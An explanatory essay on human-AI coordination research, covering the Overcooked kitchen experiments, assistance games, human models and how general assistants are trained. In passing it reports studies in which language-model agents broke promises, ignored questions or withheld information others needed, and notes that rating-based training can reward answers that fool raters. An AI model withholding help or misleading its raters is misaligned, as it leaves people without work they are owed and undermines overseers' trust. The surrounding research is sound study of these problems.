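# What human-AI coordination failures imply for aligning general assistants

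## Background: cooperative games, self-play and assistants

Human-AI coordination research studies how well an AI agent works with a person on a shared task. Much of the evidence comes from small cooperative games, because researchers can swap one partner for another and compare scores. An agent trained only with copies of itself often scores very well with those copies and much worse with people. This matters outside games because companies now build general assistants, AI systems (today usually language models) meant to help any user with open-ended tasks. Such an assistant also has to work with partners it was not trained with.

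### Two cooks in a kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a test environment based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which players run a kitchen together. Their version has two cooks on a small grid, and the only objects are onions, dishes and soups. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry the dish to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. At every timestep, each cook moves up, down, left or right, stays still, or chooses "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. Onions and dishes are unlimited, but the experiments count the score over only 400 timesteps, and the cooks can block each other's way.

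The points are the reward, which each player tries to maximize over the whole game. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the player might meet. For example, part of a cook's policy might be "If the soup is ready and my hands are empty, fetch a dish." Because both cooks receive the same 20 points, the kitchen is a common-payoff game, a game in which all players receive the same reward. A mistake by either cook therefore hurts both, whereas in Go one player's loss is the other's gain.

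Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchen layouts that require different kinds of coordination. In Cramped Room, the cooks mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to some jobs than to others and should stick to the closer ones. In Coordination Ring, the cooks have to share a loop. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the good but non-obvious strategy is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around.

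### Practice partners

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy by trial and error to increase its reward. In a two-player game, the agent needs a partner to train with, and the easiest one to get is a copy of itself. In self-play, the same policy controls both cooks, so both improve together and the developer doesn't have to recruit a human. Population-based training gives each agent several partners, though still no human ones. The developer keeps a group of agents, draws pairs from it to cook together, and occasionally replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, after making small changes to the copies' training settings.

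A kitchen often allows several equally good ways of sharing the work. On a loop, two cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk counterclockwise, as long as they agree. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. Self-play agents can safely settle on a convention because a copy will always follow it. In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues noticed that such agents usually expected one direction of travel for a given part of the job. People had no fixed preference, and the agent and the human kept colliding until the human gave way. Some conventions are much harder to guess. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints, agents trained by other researchers came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a meaning no newcomer would infer.

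The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the most reward when paired with that partner's policy. It walks clockwise if the other cook always does, and fills the lower pot if the other cook never touches it. Even a partner who plays badly has a best response, and the best response to a slow cook differs from the best response to a fast one.

Many agents instead make an optimal-partner assumption. They plan or train as if the human will play the best joint strategy or act like the agent itself. This assumption fails in Asymmetric Advantages when, for example, the human stands near the dishes and a finished soup while the agent stands by a pot that still lacks an onion. Given the floor plan, the two would do best if the human turned round to add the onion and the agent served the soup, but the human will naturally pick up a dish. An agent that expects optimal play will also go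 for a dish, and nobody brings the onion.

The alternative is to give the agent a human model, a function that predicts what a person will do in a given situation. The simplest way to get one is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning on recorded human actions. For each floor plan, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and trained a small neural network to predict a player's next action, out of six, from features such as the position of the nearest onion and the state of each pot. They then trained a reinforcement-learning agent with this clone as its partner, so that it learned something close to a best response to the clone. In their user study, such agents scored higher with real people than self-play agents did.

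Both kinds of agent face distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent encounters in training and those it encounters in use. Self-play agents in Asymmetric Advantages used only the top pot, so they had no practice with a partner who filled the bottom one. When a human partner filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. The clone learned from games between two people, but in training it is paired with an agent whose habits don't appear in those games.

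An agent's human model is misspecified when it doesn't match how people behave. One obvious case was that two cloned cooks in the kitchen game sometimes got stuck walking into each other, which the researchers fixed by forcing a random action after three timesteps in one place. Less obviously, the clones didn't adapt during a game, whereas real players worked out which route an agent kept taking and avoided it. An agent that trained with a clone therefore had no chance to learn that people adapt.

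### Assistance games

Both cooks in *Overcooked* know what counts as success, but when a person asks for help, usually only that person knows what they want. An assistance game models this situation as a common-payoff game between a human who knows the goal and an assistant who must infer it. *Overcooked* would become an assistance game if only one cook could read the order ticket. The other cook would see her reach for an onion and have to guess which dish she was making, and both would earn points only if the right dish went out.

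The idea has two origins. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the person's goal. The possible goals might be all the dishes the person could want to cook, or all the computer folders they could be trying to reach. The assistant and the person take turns, and all rewards are counted from the person's point of view. The paper calls this a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice under a reward, and the name "hidden-goal" comes from Fern and Tadepalli's *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. An earlier conference paper by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, also titled *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, already treated the goal as the hidden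 part of the state.

The other line starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the reward that the behaviour seems to pursue. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using this method to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to seek coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than one who stops to explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are. The paper instead proposes a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also known as an assistance game, in which only the human knows the reward function but the robot's reward is the human's actual reward. This gives the human an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, without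 either having to be programmed separately.

Fern and colleagues treat the human as part of the environment, with habits the assistant has to learn, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the human as a second player who may change behaviour in order to be understood. Having a second player brings back the problem of conventions, because there may be several best pairs of policies and each player may choose a policy from a different pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this coordination problem in a footnote to their 2016 paper and left it to later work.

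In either version, the human model needs the person's goal as an input, which it didn't need in the kitchen. It has to predict what a person with a given goal will do in a given situation, because the assistant uses those predictions to infer the goal from the person's actions. In a small example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes, and the person can place a block to the side or on top. A block to the side is evidence for one shape over the other only if the robot has some model of how people place blocks when they want each shape. Fern and colleagues accordingly required the assistant to have a "reasonably accurate" model of the person.

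### How developers make general assistants

Most general assistants are trained without assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant method as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback or one of its variants. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers to requests.

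Preference tuning comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to give answers with high predicted ratings. Direct preference optimisation uses less compute and learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers have also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or whether code passes its tests. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on these methods, developers who work on reasoning and agents with checkable rewards often skip preference tuning.

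The Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually complete record of one such pipeline, including the data and the intermediate versions of the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a shorter stage on long documents. Fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards follow. For the larger model, training through the long-document stage took about 47 days, and the later stages took about nine.

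The companies behind the most capable assistants disclose less, but their training looks broadly similar. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, preference data for reinforcement learning, chats used with users' permission, and synthetic text from other models. In its system card for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that crowd workers help by selecting preferred answers and that post-training steers the models towards the values in a written constitution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only diverse datasets and reinforcement learning that trains the model to reason before it answers.

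Nobody has to write down a model of human behaviour in this pipeline, but people influence it at several points. Pretraining on human text is close to behaviour cloning on a vast scale, with documents in place of recorded kitchen games, and the resulting network can predict much of what people write. Pretraining supplies a human-data prior, which is a starting distribution over behaviour, learned from records of people, that later training or planning builds on. If the training text includes synthetic text, those records are not purely human. The prior also limits later training because, as *What Broke & Why* stresses, reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt that the model never makes.

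A reward model also models people, but it predicts how a rater will score an answer, not what a user will do after reading it. Laidlaw and colleagues identify this as the difference from assistance games, which need a model of how the human will respond to the assistant's actions. They also point out that training on ratings can reward unhelpful answers that fool raters, and that scoring each reply separately discourages the assistant from asking what the user meant. When a program checks the answers instead, the reward may not involve a person at all.

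Developers make the human model explicit when they use a user simulator, a model that plays the user while they train or test an assistant. The simulator has the same role as the clone in the kitchen game, and it can be misspecified in the same way.

The parallel between a general assistant and a cooking agent trained by self-play is imperfect. The cooking agent has never encountered a human in any form, whereas the assistant has learned from trillions of words, many of them written by people. Even so, the assistant may have had little practice at working with a person towards a goal that only the person knows. Does the lesson from cooperative games apply to assistants? How much does an assistance game depend on an accurate model of the human, and what happens when the model is wrong? Can priors learned from human data replace such a model as systems scale?

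## The argument from cooperative games to assistants, and the objections

Self-play has helped produce agents that compete with human experts at Go and *Dota*. Those agents also faced a distribution shift when they first played people, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that it did little harm because the games are competitive.

### Why a weak opponent helps and a weak partner hurts

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Let u(x, y) be the agent's payoff when it follows policy x and its opponent follows policy y. Every policy x has a worst case, which is the lowest payoff that any opponent could hold it to. The minimax policy x\* is the one with the best worst case, and v is its payoff in that case. The minimax guarantee is that x\* earns at least v against any opponent, and the proof takes one line:

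u(x\*, y) ≥ min over all y′ of u(x\*, y′) = v

A perfect opponent tries to minimize the agent's payoff, so an agent that prepares for one also prepares for the worst case. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small game tree in which the agent chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right. The agent goes right because it expects a competent human to leave it with a payoff of 3 there and less on the left. If the human makes a mistake, the agent gets 7.

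They then draw a tree in which both players receive the same payoff. The agent expects the human to help it reach the best outcome, so it goes left, aiming for 8. When the human picks the wrong branch, both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. The guarantee doesn't cover this agent because it assumed its partner would make the best move instead of planning for the worst one.

Even in competitive games, the guarantee holds only for the minimax policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who plays at random, but loses every round to one who notices the habit. Self-play is therefore safe in these games only to the extent that it approaches the minimax policy.

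*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that solutions to zero-sum games are also interchangeable, meaning any optimal policy for one player can be paired with any optimal policy for the other. Common-payoff games lack this convenient property, so an agent can fail even with a flawless partner if the two have settled on different conventions, such as moving in opposite directions round a kitchen loop.

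### What a wrong prediction costs

In this invented example, the assistant's better plan depends on how likely the user is to do their part. An assistant and a user have to finish a report by the evening. Under the joint plan, each writes half, and the result is worth 8 if the user does their part and 1 if they don't. Under the safe plan, the assistant writes a shorter report alone, which is worth 4 whatever the user does. If the user does their part with probability p, the joint plan is worth 8p + (1 − p) = 1 + 7p on average. This is more than the safe plan's 4 only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%.

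The optimal-partner assumption sets p to 1, so the assistant always chooses the joint plan. With a user who does their part only 20% of the time, the joint plan earns 2.4 on average, 1.6 less than the safe plan. Some wrong estimates do little or no harm. An assistant that estimates p at 50% when it is really 90% still chooses correctly. One that estimates it at 45% when it is really 40% chooses wrongly but loses only 0.2.

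There is a general limit on this kind of loss. Let H be the way the person really behaves, Ĥ the agent's model of the person, and U(H, R) the expected payoff when the person follows H and the agent follows R. Let R\* be the best response to H, and R̂ the best response to Ĥ. The agent's loss from using the wrong model is U(H, R\*) − U(H, R̂), which is the sum of three parts:

[U(H, R\*) − U(Ĥ, R\*)] + [U(Ĥ, R\*) − U(Ĥ, R̂)] + [U(Ĥ, R̂) − U(H, R̂)]

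The middle part is zero or negative, because no policy does better against Ĥ than R̂. Each of the other two compares the same agent policy with the real person and with the model, so neither can exceed the largest such difference over all agent policies. Therefore:

loss ≤ 2 · sup over R of |U(H, R) − U(Ĥ, R)|

Here "sup" is effectively the maximum. When the assistant estimates p at 45% and the true value is 40%, it misjudges the joint plan by 0.35 and makes no error on the safe plan. The bound is then 0.7, and the actual loss is 0.2.

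So an agent with a good enough model does nearly as well as one that knows the person perfectly. But the model has to be good for every policy the agent might choose, including policies unlike those in the recorded games between people. The agent also chooses R̂ because it scores highly under the model, and that score may be too high. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit a cloned human model's errors in unfamiliar situations.

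Researchers have proved related results for agents that meet a new teammate. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) shows that, in games with payoffs between 0 and 1, if replacing one teammate with another multiplies the probability of every possible course of play by between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the agent's expected payoff changes by a factor in the same range. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) uses a similar result to argue for training with a varied group of partners, since the human then has to resemble only one of them. But requiring the probabilities to be this close is very strict over a long game. A model that overstates the probability of the person's action by 1% at each of 400 timesteps overstates the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of more than 50, even if the payoff barely changes.

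An agent could instead avoid predicting its partner and use the worst-case policy. The one-line proof still works, because it doesn't require the players to have opposing interests. But in a common-payoff game, the policy protects the agent from a partner who is sabotaging their own project. In the example, the assistant would write the short report alone even if the user did their part 95% of the time, and so give up 3.65 on average. The rule is even less useful in Forced Coordination, the kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone. The worst possible partner holds every policy to zero there, so by this standard doing nothing is as good as any other policy.

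### Shah's reasons for studying coordination

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the kitchen study, explained in 2019 why he thought such work mattered to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He called his reasons rationalizations after the fact.

One reason to study coordination was that assistance games require it. Shah thought that the framework made sense but that the games were extremely hard to solve, because the agent has to learn the goal and coordinate with the human at the same time. Most research had concentrated on learning the goal, usually in a simplified setting with only one agent. The kitchen game instead gives the agent the true reward so that researchers can study coordination separately, although a useful assistant would need to both learn the goal and coordinate.

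Later work supports him on the difficulty. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* reports that researchers still largely consider assistance games intractable, although it identifies a special class in which one round of best responses reaches an optimal solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an informed human and an uninformed assistant who interact repeatedly, and describes coordination as a "fundamental challenge" even though the two share a payoff. Its algorithms aim for 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best payoff the pair could achieve. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

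The same paper also shows how much a convention improves the guarantee. Without a convention, the guaranteed limit on the pair's shortfall from that target over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). If they agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the limit grows roughly as √T. Over 10,000 rounds, the limits are about 1,000 and 100 respectively, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

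Shah also thought researchers should work out how an AI system can coordinate with agents unlike itself, whether or not anyone uses assistance games, though he admitted he had only a broad intuition for this and no concrete story. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues more formally that several approaches to alignment involve coordination under partial information. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) counts cooperation research as safety work partly because it could help humans and AI systems escape poor equilibria, arrangements that neither side can improve by changing its behaviour alone.

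Shah expected a practical reason to matter most. He thought the best ground for optimism was that researchers would try to build useful systems, run into problems and fix them, so finding the problems sooner should help. He and Carroll therefore spent time making their code easy for others to use. Shah acknowledged that the causes of a problem may be less obvious when researchers find it early, and that they might then fix only part of it. He still expected finding problems early to improve safety on balance.

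He was also unsure that assistance games were the right approach. He thought it "reasonably likely" that they would be useful without solving every problem, and named inner alignment as one they might leave unsolved. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on. An assistant could predict people very well and still pursue a different objective.

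### The games reveal the reward

Even if the theory is right about players in a cooking game, an assistant's situation differs in several ways, most obviously because the assistant has to infer its user's goal. Mistakes about the goal might matter far more than mistakes in coordination, in which case results from the game would be of little use.

Shah answers that Carroll and colleagues fixed the reward on purpose, to isolate coordination. The coordination problem remains when the goal is unknown. An assistant that knows exactly which report its user wants can still waste time writing the half the user is already writing.

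Having to infer the goal also makes the human model more important. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. By contrast, the loss bound guarantees a small loss if the model's errors about payoffs are small for every agent policy. The 2022 paper also proves that the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the model's error under extra assumptions, including one about the mathematical form of the human's policy. In its experiments, better human models consistently gave better estimates of the reward.

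Researchers could measure how much this difference matters by testing an assistant with comparable users in two conditions and telling it the goal in only one. If the assistant knew the goal and still failed to divide the work sensibly, that would be a coordination failure of the kind seen in the kitchen game.

### Language models start from human text

Pretraining might already give a language model the knowledge of people that a cooking agent trained by self-play lacks. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a position paper on teams of AI agents, claims that objectives stated in language are "inherently more aligned with human intent". It suggests that an instruction such as "work together smoothly" might be enough to produce cooperation, but presents this as something to investigate.

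Broad training might also help. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, but they concede that an agent trained to work in any kitchen might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, including the ones people use.

The objection gets some support from games in which players have to make the same choice without communicating. People trying to name the same number between 1 and 100 often pick 1, 50 or 100, because those numbers stand out. Such choices are called focal points. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave language models 28 similar questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to guess another player's answer or to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning didn't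 help, and one model's long deliberations often ended in an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in a shuffled list. But when asked for the most culturally relevant option, the models matched or exceeded people on both sets.

Those scores measure how often models agree with other models, so they resemble self-play scores more than tests with people. Aharon and colleagues also paired models with recorded human choices in a game about dividing disks, which penalizes both players if they disagree about who gets a disk. The larger of two OpenAI models was evidently the better partner in this game, since with the standard prompt the human side earned an average of 32.0 alongside it and 18.8 alongside the smaller one.

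But human text doesn't automatically give a model a good picture of its users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when prompted to act as a user, passed a test of naturalness only 10.2% of the time. Partner mismatch can also return in later training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found that practice with a role-playing model gave an assistant no measurable advantage with real people, while practice with a simulator trained on real users' messages gave it one.

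A stronger test of the objection would pair the same language model with people before and after it trains with artificial partners. If training on human text is enough for a model to work well with people, it should still do so after training with artificial partners.

### Assistants can ask questions

In the report example, the assistant could ask the user whether they will write their half. vitalab (2019) raised an early version of this objection in a short review of the kitchen study, noting that the study left out communication, which *StarCraft* and *Dota* players use extensively.

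Asking helps, but the assistant still has to predict the user to know when to ask. Suppose the user always answers accurately. If p is 50%, the better plan is worth 4.5 on average, and asking first raises that to 6. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the burden on the user's time and patience is less than 1.5. If p is 95%, that limit falls to 0.15. An assistant that assumes an optimal partner will calculate no benefit from asking, so it will never ask.

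Understanding a message can also depend on conventions. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, studied this in Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards and rely on their partner's hints about colour and number. For each card played, they calculated how likely it was to fail given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. Human pairs failed about 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. Their partners' choice of hints evidently carried extra information, although the gap doesn't show how much of it came from shared conventions. The games came from a website whose community publishes a system of conventions, so many of these players probably used conventions more than casual players do.

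People did much worse with a partner that chose hints without reasoning about intent. Fukushima and colleagues also analysed games that people had played with three AI agents from an earlier study. Based only on the literal content of the hints, the cards people played had a similar chance of failing with all three agents, between 38% and 41%. In practice, people failed 34.4% of the time with the agent that didn't reason about intent, and as little as 14.4% of the time with an agent that did. Two participants made over half of the human plays, but the contrast also held when the researchers compared the same person's games with different agents.

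*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that open-ended messages didn't solve the coordination problem for pairs of coding agents, although an assistant that can write whole sentences has a much easier task than a Hanabi player. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, and the two could message each other at any time. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that did both jobs. Communication reduced conflicts between their changes but didn't raise the success rate, and agents sometimes ignored direct questions or broke promises. These results come from 2025 models working with other models, and a human partner might have noticed that a question went unanswered and asked again.

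The objection would be much stronger if assistants stopped failing with real users once allowed to ask unlimited questions. If many failures remained, researchers could check whether the assistants had asked the wrong questions or misunderstood the answers.

### People adapt

Agents trained with a human model had a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is partly because people can adapt to an agent's habits. If users can learn an assistant's habits, its developer may not need such a good model of the users' habits.

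This makes the user do the adapting, and the result may not be very good. A cook who always gives way avoids collisions, but the pair may still be taking the slower route. Dafoe and colleagues have a similar concern about society. Cooperation builds on established norms and vocabularies, so widespread use of early AI systems could lock in poor ones.

Adaptation also gives the assistant more to predict. In the loss bound, H would have to describe how the person responds to everything that has happened so far, and Ĥ would have to predict what the person learns along the way. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) examines a simple case in which a simulated person chooses repeatedly among several options while learning which gives the most reward. Assistants that modeled the person as learning generally did better than assistants that assumed near-optimal choices, even when their model of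 how the person learned was wrong. But some errors were serious. When the simulated person usually chose the option that looked best so far and occasionally chose at random, only an assistant with the correct model of this behavior helped.

To learn how far people will adapt to an assistant, researchers would need to follow the same users for weeks, not just a single session, record whether the user or the assistant changed, and then replace the assistant with a new version. If users adjusted quickly each time and ended up with a good division of work, developers would have less need for an accurate model of human behavior.

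### Competence and aims

The colliding cook isn't working against its partner and would benefit from giving way, so it fails through lack of competence. Someone worried about AI systems with the wrong aims might therefore conclude that the cooking game has little to do with alignment.

Dafoe and colleagues similarly distinguish alignment research, which tries to give an AI agent the preferences its human principal intends, from cooperation research, which takes everyone's preferences as given. If alignment succeeds, the human and the agent have a pure common interest, which Dafoe and colleagues call an "edge case" among cooperation problems. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls games of this kind "a particularly easy case", because they lack the conflicts of interest that make cooperation hard.

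The objection holds for the kitchen game, which can't test whether an agent has the right aims because the researchers supplied them. Aims and competence are harder to separate when an assistant has to learn the goal from its user. A bad model of a partner causes collisions in the game, but an assistant with a bad model of its user may infer the wrong goal and pursue it very competently.

General capability doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a language model in a game where each held information that the others needed for their tasks. Sending information carried no penalty, and the researchers told every copy to cooperate and maximize the group's revenue. Copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple cooperative program, while copies of the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many.

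Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. The o3 group reached only 15% of the program's total when software made all the requests and the agents just had to answer them and submit their tasks, but 95% when software answered every request. So the o3 agents could do the tasks, but they often failed to send what others asked for. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, scored above 90% when software made the requests.

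In this game, unlike in the kitchen, sending information didn't increase the sender's own revenue, even though the instructions made group revenue the goal. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of the models that had been withholding information. The eight models Yadav and colleagues tested are also older, and each worked only with copies of itself.

A similar experiment with people could help show whether an assistant coordinates badly because of its competence or its aims. Researchers could give the assistant an accurate prediction of what its user is about to do and check that it can carry out the task. If it then coordinates well, its main weakness was predicting people. If it still withholds help, better predictions of people won't fix the problem.

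## Theory: how assistance games depend on the human model

An assistant uses its human model to infer its user's goal, so a wrong model can lead it to infer the wrong goal. How accurate does the model have to be, and could an assistant learn it just by watching people?

### The formal game

Most of this literature calls the assistant a robot, even when it is only software. In the definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an assistance game has a set of world states s, a set of human actions h and a set of robot actions a. The transition function T(s′ | s, h, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. The human's goal is θ. At the start, chance picks θ and the first state from a prior distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At every timestep, both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward, r(s, h,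 a; θ). If the human follows policy H and the robot follows policy R, their joint return is

J(H, R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

Here E is the average over goals and chance events. The discount factor γ ranges from 0 to 1, and later rewards count for less when it is below 1. J is the payoff U from the loss bound, averaged over the possible goals.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) use a cooking game as their example in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) and can't tell the robot which. On each turn, each player adds one unit of an ingredient or waits. Both earn 1 if they finish the right recipe and 0 otherwise.

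Choosing H and R together is a problem with two decision-makers. Suppose instead that the human's policy is fixed and depends only on the state and the goal. The robot can then treat the human as part of its environment, and it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker can't see the whole state. The hidden part is θ. The robot keeps a belief b(θ), a probability for each goal, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each human action:

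b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · Ĥ(h | s, θ)

The symbol ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and Ĥ is its human model. Before it acts, the robot calculates the value of each of its own actions:

Q(s, b, a) = Σ over θ of b(θ) · Σ over h of Ĥ(h | s, θ) · [ r(s, h, a; θ) + γ · Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, h, a) · V(s′, b′) ]

V(s′, b′) is the most the robot can expect to earn from the next state with its updated belief.

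The human model appears in both formulas. In the first, it is the likelihood, which turns an action into evidence about the goal. In the second, it is a forecast of what the person will do next. If she is about to add the meat, for example, the robot should add something else. The kitchen game tests only the forecast, because its goal is known.

### Why a sensible person breaks the robot's assumptions

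The obvious model of the human is an expert who acts as if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to such a person, but that the person may have a reason to behave differently once the robot responds this way.

In their example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If the robot assumes that she just maximizes the value of her own two items, it infers from two staples that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

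If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so an expert would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, whereas if she made one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. She does better to make one of each, because she loses 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. The same reasoning applies whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), whereas the robot assumed that she would make one of each at only a single value of θ.

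A robot that expects near-perfect behaviour is also harder to teach. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected its teacher to be, and the robot did best at an intermediate setting. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from watching. One that expected near-perfect behaviour predicted the same path for many different goals, so the teacher could not show it which goal was hers.

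### Literal and pedagogic humans

Perhaps the robot should expect to be taught, but some people will just get on with the task, and the robot may not know which people those are. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse for the robot to expect teaching from someone who isn't teaching or to miss the teaching of someone who is. A literal human pursues the goal directly, and a literal robot assumes that the human is literal. A pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach a literal robot the goal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic.

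In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to infer from a person's route whether walking on the grass is allowed too. If grass is forbidden, both literal and pedagogic humans take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking that "allowed" and "forbidden" are equally likely, and then sees the person take the pavement. The literal robot calculates

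P(allowed | pavement) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

The pedagogic robot replaces the first ½ × ½ with 0, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed, so its answer is 0. If grass is allowed and the human is literal, she takes the pavement half the time, and the pedagogic robot then becomes certain that grass is forbidden. The literal robot also considers this more likely in those cases, but it remains unsure and could still check.

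Payoffs show what that is worth. Suppose the robot then has an errand of its own. Cutting across the grass gains 4 if grass is allowed and loses 4 if it isn't, the pavement is worth 0, and asking someone about the rule costs 1. After seeing the person take the pavement, the literal robot asks, since a one-in-three chance of gaining 4 is worth more than 1. The pedagogic robot takes the pavement without asking. The average payoffs are:

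| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.25 | 1 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.5 | 2 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order in every common-payoff game. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. So a literal robot with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

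The proof assumes that both players share the payoff, that each robot responds perfectly to the human it expects, and that real people match one of the two descriptions exactly. It doesn't assume that people are rational, but the pedagogic human must do at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human would.

Which robot to build depends on how many people teach, so the ranking alone doesn't settle it. In the errand example, the pedagogic robot scores 0.5 higher than the literal robot with each pedagogic human and 0.25 lower with each literal one, so it does better on average if more than a third of people are pedagogic. The literal robot has the better worst case.

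### The test with human data

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from 60 people recruited online by Ho and colleagues for an earlier study. Participants moved through small grids towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points per step, which makes eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, participants earned money only for their own points. In the pedagogic condition, participants were told that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn that person's points. Participants in the pedagogic condition more often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles.

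Milli and Dragan then had literal and pedagogic robots guess the reward function from these routes. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better when simulated humans followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers didn't match the model.

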